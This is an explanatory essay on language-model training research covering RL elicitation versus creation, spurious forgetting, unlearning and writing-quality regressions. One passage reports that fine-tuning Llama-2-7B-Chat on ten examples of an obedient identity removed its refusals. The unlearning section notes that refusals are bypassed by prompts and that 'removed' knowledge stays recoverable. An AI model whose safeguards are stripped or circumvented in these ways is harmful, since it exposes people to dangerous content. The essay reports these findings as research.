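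In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can search for information. They argue that such an agent has two budgets, the number of attempts k and the number of rounds T in which it can use its tool. More attempts cannot always make up for fewer rounds. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally has to search for the director first and then for the nationality, so more attempts won't help if each allows only one search.

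The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 search questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds per attempt. On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. With a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse (33.5% against 36.3%), but it moved ahead after about four attempts and its lead kept growing. Yue and colleagues' experiments showed the opposite pattern.

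A difference of five to one is weak evidence on its own, because six changes would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The control shows how easily questions switch between solved and unsolved. On 100 mathematics problems, for which the model had received no training, it gained three and lost three. The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger evidence. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the two-search questions. The model trained by reward solved nine that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved. This shows that the two kinds of training have different effects, but it doesn't show that reward training took the model beyond what it could already do.

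Zhai and colleagues' explanation is also closer to the view that training brings out existing abilities than their title suggests. They think training shifted probability towards the strategies the starting model already used that more often led to a right answer, and added few new ones. Neither model benefited from extra rounds after two searches, so the trained model had not learned to carry out longer chains of searches.

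### How many attempts should count

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's limits as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition makes it impossible for training to create anything, because with unlimited attempts even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks its tokens at random, would solve every problem, and so would nearly any language model. (Some sampling methods do rule out the least likely tokens, as Yue and colleagues' did, but that is a setting the tester can change.)

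Researchers stop after 64, 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts, and their conclusion can depend on where they stop. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would succeed given an astronomical number of attempts, but reply that their starting models succeed within a practical number. This is a reasonable defence, though what counts as practical varies between users and from year to year.

More attempts also allow more lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Real models don't guess evenly, but a model with more varied answers will get more right by luck. Training that makes a model settle on one answer would then lower its pass@k without reducing its ability. This may account for part of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found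 on competition problems. It can't easily account for all of it, because they found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests. Lucky guessing also weakens the evidence from Cai and colleagues, whose clearest gains were on AIME, where several starting models scored below 23%.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose defining elicitation and creation relative to a finite budget. The budget limits samples, search, training, and how far the model may depart from the original. They call the set of behaviours a model can produce within this budget its "accessible support". Post-training is elicitation if it makes behaviour within this set more probable, and creation if it changes the set.

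They connect this to a formula for training that rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. If p₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to question x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of such training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(R/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn nothing and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 96%. To anyone who tested the model once before and once after, this would look like a new ability. If the right answer had started at one in a trillion, the same training would raise it only to about one in 45 million.

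In actual training, unlike in the formula, the model learns only from answers it happens to write, so a one-in-a-trillion answer would almost certainly never earn a reward. Some training methods also leave out the penalty. The formula still explains how reweighting can produce a dramatic improvement on one problem and none on another.

Li and Liu describe a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. The model produces behaviours in "basins" routinely, and those in "tails" only after many attempts. Behaviours behind "barriers" require a series of unlikely steps. The formula no longer applies to behaviours beyond these, to which the starting model gives practically no probability.

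On this account, both camps are partly right. The 29 problems that Du and colleagues studied lay in the tail or nearer, so training elicited the solutions. Wang and colleagues' five-step example counts as creation if the limit is 128 attempts, but as elicitation if it is 1,024. Cai and colleagues' method may well be creation, but the teacher was partly responsible. We also can't tell from the name of a training method whether it creates abilities. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions extended what a model could do in Yue and colleagues' experiment, but fine-tuning on expert searches reduced it in Zhai and colleagues'.

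The proposal's weakness is that the answer depends largely on the chosen budget. Li and Liu accept that there is no single correct way to measure accessible support, and they ask researchers to state the starting model, sampling method, scoring method and budget. Instead of "RLVR created this ability", a researcher would then write "RLVR brought this task within reach of 128 attempts, and it wasn't before", which is a more modest claim but one that other people can check.

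### Where the results agree

The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The table shows how many problems the starting model never solved within the budget, and how many of those it could solve after training.

| Study | Task | Attempts per problem | Became solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | School word problems gained by training | 64 | None, because the starting model had solved all 29 |
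| Zhai and colleagues | Questions needing two searches in sequence | 64 | 5 of 23 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chains of two to five invented operations | 128 | 22.6%, counting only success rates of at least 12.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics, with help from a teacher | 256 | 226 of 538 |

The effect of training seems to depend on how close a task is to what the starting model can already do. If the model sometimes solves a problem, RLVR makes it solve that problem more often. If it never solves the whole problem but can sometimes do each part, training on the parts can enable it to solve the whole. If it can't do the parts either, it earns no rewards to learn from and needs information from another source, such as a teacher's solutions. Zhai and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. They think shifting probability can extend what a model solves only if the starting model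 already uses the right strategies occasionally.

This interpretation draws on studies that used different models, tasks and budgets, and none of them varied nearness while holding everything else fixed. Their models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the training was mostly short. The largest developers train by reward on a much greater scale, where the indirect effect of easier problems on harder ones may extend further.

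### An experiment that would separate the views

Wang and colleagues' invented systems would suit a decisive experiment, because researchers can make chains of any length and know that no model has seen the answers. The researchers would first teach the starting model the answer format, so that formatting errors could not explain a failure. They would measure how often it gets single operations right, train it by reward on single operations without a teacher, and then test it on increasingly long chains, checking the steps as well as the answers. A control group would receive random rewards, because Du and colleagues cite research in which even meaningless rewards improved accuracy by bringing out what a model had learned in pretraining.

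Longer chains pull the two views apart. If training raises success on each step from 30% to 70% and nothing else changes, the average number of attempts needed for one success would be as follows:

| Steps in the chain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 410 | 6 |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 35 |
| 20 | about 29 billion | about 1,250 |

A patient tester could show that the starting model already solved the five-step problem, but nobody could show this for the twenty-step problem, and it would be odd to keep saying that the starting model can solve it. Yet training would improve results on both for the same reason, by making each step more reliable. If the results matched this table, the remaining disagreement would be about what "ability" means and how large the budget should be.

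We would learn more from either of two other results. If the trained model solved chains more often than the product of its single-step success rates predicts, it would have learned something that practice on the steps doesn't explain, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Alternatively, the starting model might solve short chains far less often than its own single-step rates predict, even with worked examples of chains in the prompt, while the trained model solved them as often as its rates predict. Training by reward would then have taught the model to combine steps it could already do.

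## When a model stops doing something, has it lost the ability?

Training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well. In the multiplication example, the model got four-digit products wrong after the developer trained it on insurance letters. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in the small neural networks of the time. Their work left open whether new training erases what a network has learned or only stops the network from using it.

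When a model scores low on an old task after new training, the score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or stopped using it. Erasure is the obvious explanation, because a network uses the same weights for everything and new training changes them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the old knowledge as destroyed and impossible to recover without retraining.

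In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found an early sign that a model can stop using an ability without losing it. They showed that a different prompt could restore abilities a language model seemed to have lost, according to *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). The training had therefore turned learned skills into latent abilities instead of erasing them.

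### The recovery test

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured how much a model retains after such a loss. They invented people and gave each one a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and an employer's city. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and it later rose only to about 20%.

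To find out whether the facts were still there, the researchers took copies of the model at many points in its training. They fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The facts were random, so learning one person's birthday could not help with anybody else's, and a model that had lost the facts in the second half would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end still scored 96%. This test was also stricter than the ordinary score, because it required the whole answer to be right and not just the first token.

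Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the new training disrupted "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing the earlier training. Freezing the lower layers of the network raised accuracy on old tasks after the new training from 11% to 44%, while the other remedies they tried reached at most 22%. Even 44% is well below the accuracy measured in the recovery test.

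Existing models have shown similar reversals. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a safety test, but after training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence, because refusing is a propensity rather than an ability, and it is simple enough that ten examples might have taught it again. In another experiment, a model was trained on eight tasks in turn, including code completion and mathematics. Its accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during training on other tasks. Reteaching is a less likely explanation there, unless the later tasks used the same methods or answer formats.

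### How facts can vanish and return

Palit and colleagues studied a case where the training that hid the old facts also brought them back. They too used invented people, in two groups of 2,000 called A and B. For every attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for group A and the other for group B. Once a small network could recall all the facts, they trained it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

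Recall of group A's facts fell to 53% by step 30. It then climbed back to 93% without further training on those facts, before declining slowly to 75%. Palit and colleagues call the three phases collapse, recovery and erosion. Recall of group B's facts barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

In a simpler version of the network, recall of group A fell further, to 12%. But for 86% of group A's facts, the network still ranked the right answer above every other answer in group A's half. Recall fell because the network ranked answers from the other half above the right ones.

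For example, suppose there are only four birthplaces, with Lyon and Turin in the first half and Osaka and Perth in the second. The network gives each city a score and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Anna, from group A, was born in Lyon, and Ben, from group B, was born in Perth. Training on new people born in Osaka and Perth then adds 5 to both cities' scores, whoever the question is about.

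| Question | Lyon | Turin | Osaka | Perth | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, before | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Lyon |
| Anna, after | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | Osaka |
| Ben, before | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Perth |
| Ben, after | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 | Perth |

The network seems to retain information about where Anna was born, even though the probability it gives the right answer, Lyon, drops from 97% to 21%. Lyon still scores 5 points higher than Turin, and subtracting 5 from the scores of Osaka and Perth would restore the right answer.

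### Why all the old facts move together

To explain why training on new people changes the scores for everyone, Palit and colleagues built a minimal associative memory, a network that links keys (the subjects of facts) to values (the answers). Its vocabulary has 32 answers in two halves. Each key is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is the same for all facts, eᵢ is random and specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. Real questions share structure too, since "The hometown of Anna is" and "The hometown of Ben is" differ only in the name. The first layer of weights turns a key into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the network. A normalization step rescales every hidden state to the same length, and the second layer turns the result into scores.

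Training on a new fact b changes the first layer to reduce the error δ_b on that fact. This also moves the hidden state of an old fact a, by an amount that depends on how much the two keys overlap. The random parts of the keys hardly overlap, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. The hidden state hₐ of each old fact therefore changes at about the same rate,

dhₐ/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error over the new facts. If the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the errors would mostly cancel out. When they all come from one half, every error includes a push towards that half, and the pushes add up.

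The shared push also acts much faster than the network learns the individual facts. A new fact's error affects its own hidden state with a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the researchers' simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared part had 64 times the weight. The network learns that the answers are in the second half long before it learns which answer goes with which person.

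Normalization explains the recovery. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies one person has length 3. With no shift, rescaling the state to length 1 gives that part a length of 1. If a shift of length 4 is added at right angles to it, the whole state has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and rescaling leaves the individual part at 0.6. The shift also shrinks the individual parts of the new facts. At first this helps the network, because those parts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift weakens those too, so further training reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again.

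In simplified form, if s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual parts, the shift grows or shrinks in proportion to

σ · m_shared − s · m_individual

Here m_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts, and m_individual measures the same for the new facts' individual parts. Early on, m_shared is positive and m_individual is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. Later, m_shared is near zero and m_individual is positive, so the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the second term disappears, and in the simulations the old facts never came back.

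Erosion has a different cause. Training also moves each old hidden state slightly in its own direction, and nothing reverses these movements. When the researchers blocked the shared shift throughout training, the collapse never happened, but after 5,000 steps the memory recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts during training also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. It raised recall of the other old facts from 17% to 50% at the lowest point, but only from 54% to 62% at the end. A remedy that prevents the collapse may therefore do little about the lasting loss.

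### Bringing the old facts back

If a shared shift in scores hides the old facts, removing the shift should restore recall. In the small language network whose recall had fallen to 53%, subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores raised recall at the same point to 99%.

Palit and colleagues then tried this on OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. In one run they fine-tuned it on invented people with random attributes, and in another on real but little-known products and their manufacturers. Then they calculated the change in each weight matrix and removed its largest single component, which made up about 15% of the change's squared size.

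| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The real edit also made the model lose many of the new facts, so it may have only returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared each edited model with an ordinary model from the stage of training where it had the same score on the new facts. In the products run, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the lead was smaller, 79% against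 72%.

Without the edit, the old facts partly recovered in the run with invented people but never in the run with products. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product is often a clue to its maker, as a car model is to its carmaker. The shared direction would then stay useful for the new facts, so training would not tend to remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

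These experiments tested facts, not skills, and the researchers chose the new facts so that their answers would not overlap with the old ones. Long multiplication is a procedure that runs over many tokens, and a shift that hides a one-off answer, such as a city, may not hide it in the same way. Perhaps the insurance letters pushed all of the model's output towards the style of a letter and three solved examples pushed it back, but these experiments don't test that.

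### Four ways to tell hidden from gone

The developer of the insurance model has several ways to find out whether the model can still multiply. The easiest is to try other prompts, such as the three solved multiplications that brought the right answers back. When a prompt works, that is good evidence that the model still had the ability, unless the examples were detailed enough to teach the method. Failing to find such a prompt is only weak evidence that the ability is gone.

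The developer could also retrain the model on a few multiplications and see how quickly it improves, but retraining may teach the skill again. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of steps needed means little without a baseline. A proper control would be an otherwise identical model that never learned to multiply, trained on the same examples. No such model exists for most pretrained systems, and an earlier version of the model would be a poor substitute because it would also differ in its general ability to learn.

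Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem for facts by retraining on some and testing on others. That doesn't work for multiplication, because practising some products should help with the rest. Deeb and Roger say their version of the test has the same limit, and give coding as an example of an ability it can't cover. So the most convincing evidence of spurious forgetting comes from a kind of test that is hard to use on skills.

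A tester can also examine the model's internal states, for example by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the carried digits of a multiplication in the network's activity. Even if the probe finds them, the model may not be using them. The ability may also remain when the probe finds nothing, since a probe detects only what is active at the time. Deeb and Roger report that probes found little in models treated with one method for removing knowledge, although hand-written prompts could still extract that knowledge.

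Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes classifying forgetting automatically by comparing a model's internal states before and after training. The method counts forgetting as real if the average state over a task's data has moved beyond a set distance. Wang reports that it identifies the type of forgetting correctly about 86% to 91% of the time. But Palit and colleagues found that the average state moved a long way during the collapse even though the facts survived, so a rule based on the average could easily label hidden facts as lost.

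Finally, the developer could undo part of the weight change, which requires a copy of the old weights. Undoing all of it would only restore the old model, which proves nothing about the new one. The test is convincing only if undoing a small part restores the ability and the tester chose that part without looking at the old task. Palit and colleagues met both conditions and added the comparisons with a random component and with earlier stages of training. A failed edit would not show that the ability had gone, because the change that hides it may be spread over many components. In their simpler network, the edit raised recall only from 12% to 57%.

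### Removing knowledge on purpose

Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge, such as how to make weapons. They can train it to refuse requests for that knowledge, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove the knowledge from the weights.

Deeb and Roger count unlearning as successful only if it removes all information about the target fact from the model's weights. Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. After unlearning, the weights should be the same as if the true year had been 1949, apart from chance variation in training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero.

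One study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. After unlearning, the researchers retrained the model on 628 of the questions it was meant to have forgotten and tested it on 157 others, chosen so that the first set gave away little about the second. For knowledge from pretraining, the model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it. Guessing inflates this ratio somewhat, since the questions had four options. If the original model scored 70%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the ratio would still be 81%.

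The result was different for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. They taught a model random birthdays, then applied the same three methods. One method again left most of the facts recoverable, but the ratio was below 35% for the other two. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31% after the retraining, so those two methods probably left little to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They warn that testing an unlearning method on knowledge added by fine-tuning may make the method look better than it is.

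*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods for agents, notes that methods which change a model's weights usually rely on its answers to a separate set of questions to show what knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such answers can badly understate how much remains. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and act while the model runs, for instance by altering its input or internal activity. *K-Bench* observes that these may suppress an answer without changing the underlying representation.

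Filtering the material out before pretraining avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the model never learns the facts. Deeb and Roger dismissed this as impractical, since it means searching an enormous amount of text and pretraining again. For a developer already planning to train a new model, only the search is extra work. But a filtered model could still infer some of the missing facts from others, or get them from its prompt or later training.

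### Does training by reward forget less?

How much a model forgets may depend on how it learns the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using example answers in some runs and rewards in others. They tried dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and maintaining scores on six unrelated benchmarks. For the same gain on the new task, training by reward left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while training on examples lowered them, most when the new task was mathematics.

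Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and training by reward settles on one close to what the model already does. Suppose a question has two right answers, X and Y, and the model gives X 60% of the time, Y 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Ideal reward training removes the wrong answer and keeps the other two in proportion, giving X 75% and Y 25%. Training on examples that all use Y would give Y 100%. Both models are now always right, but the second has changed far more. A standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

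KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln[q(y)/p(y)]

where p is the old distribution of answers and q the new one. It comes to ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 for training by reward and ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 for training on Y.

The best predictor of forgetting was this measure with p and q exchanged, calculated on the new task. In a toy experiment with images, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models, it accounted for 71%. The toy task was simple enough for the researchers to work out which correct labels would change the network least, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than training by reward. So training by reward seems to cause less forgetting because it keeps the model close to its existing answers, and training on well-chosen examples can do the same.

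Later studies support the difference between the methods more clearly than the explanation for it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that training by reward causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation used only six data points. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods changed a model by almost the same amount on a different measure of distance, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance with one method and 95% with the other.

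Other research looks for causes of forgetting that a single distance would miss. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that in one 3-billion-parameter model, training by reward preserved more of the internal circuits behind the old abilities, but the model learned the new task more slowly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that even entirely correct examples can cause forgetting, because the trained model also learns their style. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the source of the examples matters too. A Qwen model trained on solutions from a larger Qwen model forgot much less than a Gemma model trained on the same solutions, and on one test of scientific knowledge the Qwen model did better than the models trained by reward.

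Mixing in examples that resemble the original training data also reduces forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined such examples with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The combination cut forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing what the model learned about the new task.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) is the most direct challenge, arguing that training on examples makes models forget far less than earlier papers reported. With a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples, models made similar gains on the new task and forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied their settings and compared the best results, so careless tuning may not explain the whole gap they found, but any comparison of two training methods depends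 on how well each was tuned.

Shenfeld and colleagues counted any fall in scores on the old benchmarks as forgetting, whether or not it was recoverable, so some of that forgetting may have been spurious. Palit and colleagues found that higher learning rates deepened the collapse, so part of what careful tuning prevents may be a temporary loss of access. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites research in which training by reward restored abilities that a model had lost during training on examples. Training by reward needs occasional successes to reinforce, so those abilities were probably latent, unless practice on easier problems had rebuilt them.

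## Does a model have to give up one skill to gain another?

In late January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions from developers at a public meeting. He agreed with users' complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another.

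Altman seems to have used "bandwidth" to mean the company's resources, not a limit inside the model. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. He also said the future lay mostly in very good general-purpose models, and that even coding models should write well.

Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator is more pessimistic. In the firm's *Requests for Startups*, he claims that models have become worse at writing as they have become better at coding and mathematics. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes his explanation in full. Friedman calls the problem structural, because the rewards that make models good at code also flatten their style. He adds that the big developers will always put coding ahead of style if they have to choose, which is closer to Altman's explanation. Friedman was inviting applications from startups that want to build better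 writing models, and he gives no measurements.

### Did the writing get worse, and did it recover?

Arena (2026) ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. On 22 November 2026, its creative-writing list of 425 models included these four from OpenAI, shown here in order of release:

| Model | Rank for creative writing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 71 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 163 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 83 |
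| GPT-5.2 (High) | 145 |

The votes support the complaint, since GPT-5.2 ranks well below GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 ranks lower still, and GPT-5.1 almost matches GPT-4.5. If each gain in reasoning had reduced the writing skill of OpenAI's models, one would expect a steadier decline. No OpenAI model was in the top 15. Ranks can exaggerate differences, though, because a small gap in votes can separate many closely matched models.

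Quick votes may not be the best test of prose. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, argues that casual voters reward confident, polished answers and miss faults that take longer to notice. Its example is a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. For Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing. Surge AI converts their judgements into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess.

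An Elo rating depends on which other models are in the comparison, so ratings from two editions of the leaderboard aren't directly comparable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both an older and a newer edition, so it can serve as a reference point. A model rated d points below it should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of their comparisons.

| Model | Edition | Rating | Points below Gemini 3.1 Pro | Expected wins against it |
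|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Older | 990 | 103 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | Older | 1029 | 64 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | Older | 1022 | 71 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer | 1061 | 8 | 49% |

Judging by the published confidence intervals, each gap is uncertain by about 30 points, so the narrowing from 103 points to 8 is probably not due to chance. OpenAI's writing seems to have recovered a good deal. This comparison assumes that Surge AI didn't change its tasks or judging standards between the editions. The entries used here for both editions don't include GPT-4.5, so they can't show whether OpenAI has exceeded the standard that Altman set.

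These results seem to conflict with Friedman's claim that rewarding a model for coding necessarily flattens its style. Anthropic has focused on models that write code, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 is first on Arena's creative-writing list and Claude Fable 5 is first in Surge's newer edition. Still, a large enough model might be good at both even if the two skills competed within it.

### Four causes that look alike

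If a model gets worse at writing as it gets better at coding, there are at least four possible causes. The developer may have spent too little time and data on writing. The model's default style may have changed, though it can still write in the old style when asked. Training on code may have interfered with writing because both depend on the same weights. Or the network's storage capacity may be full, so that learning more about code leaves less room for everything else.

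To a user, all four look the same, but they predict different responses to treatment:

| Cause | Asking for better writing | A little retraining on good prose | A larger model trained in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | Helps slightly | Helps, and more examples help more | Helps slightly |
| Changed default style | Restores the old writing | Restores it after a few examples | Makes no difference |
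| Interference | Helps if the skill is only hidden | Restores it, perhaps at some cost to coding | Reduces the problem |
| Full storage | Doesn't help | Restores it only by displacing something else | Solves the problem |

The causes can also occur together. For example, a company short of time may be slow to notice interference or correct a bad default style.

The best evidence that OpenAI put too little effort into GPT-5.2's writing is that Altman said so, although a temporary lack of attention is also the least worrying explanation he could give investors and customers. OpenAI's release announcement fits his account because, as Search Engine Journal notes, it featured spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and coding, and mentioned writing only briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent recovery also fits his account, but a corrected style or training that interfered less with writing could explain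 it too.

There is some evidence that default styles change from version to version. Fogarty reports that Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found a sharp rise in answers containing "I'd". This is a change in habit, and a user can ask the model to avoid the phrase. GPT-5.2 Chat also scored 39 points higher than GPT-5.2 with Surge's professional writers, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Aigazine reports that an updated chat version of GPT-5.2 gained 40 points on Arena's general text leaderboard, enough to win about 56% of comparisons with the earlier version. If these versions share most of their training, changes made fairly late in training can noticeably affect how much people like a model's answers.

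A direct test would be to give GPT-5.2 detailed style instructions and a few passages by GPT-4.5, then have professional writers compare new work from both models without knowing which model wrote each piece. The instructions might well fix the tone and sentence length. They are less likely to fix errors like the chair in the diner, because keeping track of a scene over many pages is a skill rather than a style. If the prompt restored the tone but not the coherence, that would suggest users had been complaining about two different problems.

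### Interference and the alignment tax

The longest-studied form of interference is the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities when a developer trains a model to be helpful and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that mild measures such as a suitable prompt did not make large models less capable.

Training caused a clearer loss of skill. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded GPT-3 for answers that people preferred. The model followed instructions much better but got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reward training, most of the losses shrank, although some remained. This suggests that the new training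 interfered with the old skills, because a network with no spare capacity would have had to give up something else to keep them.

The loss also depended on model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports that small models did much worse on other tests after training with human feedback, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Both interference and full storage predict this result, so we can't use it to decide between them.

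Another experiment better distinguishes between the two explanations. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's weights from before and after RLHF. This balanced new behaviour and old abilities better than the more elaborate methods they tested. Averaging adds no capacity, so at least part of the loss must have come from how RLHF changed the weights rather than from a lack of room.

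*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined safety training in models that reason at length. The training made these models refuse harmful requests more often but lowered their accuracy on reasoning problems. Accuracy fell more when the training examples gave a brief, fixed refusal than when they included reasoning before the answer. One possible reason is that the brief refusals were less like what the models already wrote. That would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training keeps them close to their existing answers.

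GPT-5.2 raises the opposite question of whether training in reasoning and coding weakens other skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found almost no loss when they trained a small model by reward, but their benchmarks didn't measure the quality of prose. A reward based only on whether an answer is right doesn't encourage readable sentences, so a model's writing could get worse without affecting any score the developer tracks. This is the plausible part of Friedman's argument, but it gives a reason to expect damage only while nobody measures or rewards the quality of the writing.

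### How full are large models?

Two groups have estimated how much information a network can store per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of fact they could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn and so have to be memorized. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

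Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. At these rates it could store between 0.8 and 1.5 trillion bits, or 100 to 180 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 trillion characters. English carries about one bit of information per character for a reader who knows the language, so the training text held about 40 to 75 times as much information as the model could store.

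Large models are already full in the sense that they can't memorize everything they read, but they can still acquire skills. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more text than it could store, it memorized less of each example and relied more on general patterns. A general method saves space, since a model that has learned long multiplication doesn't need to store millions of separate products.

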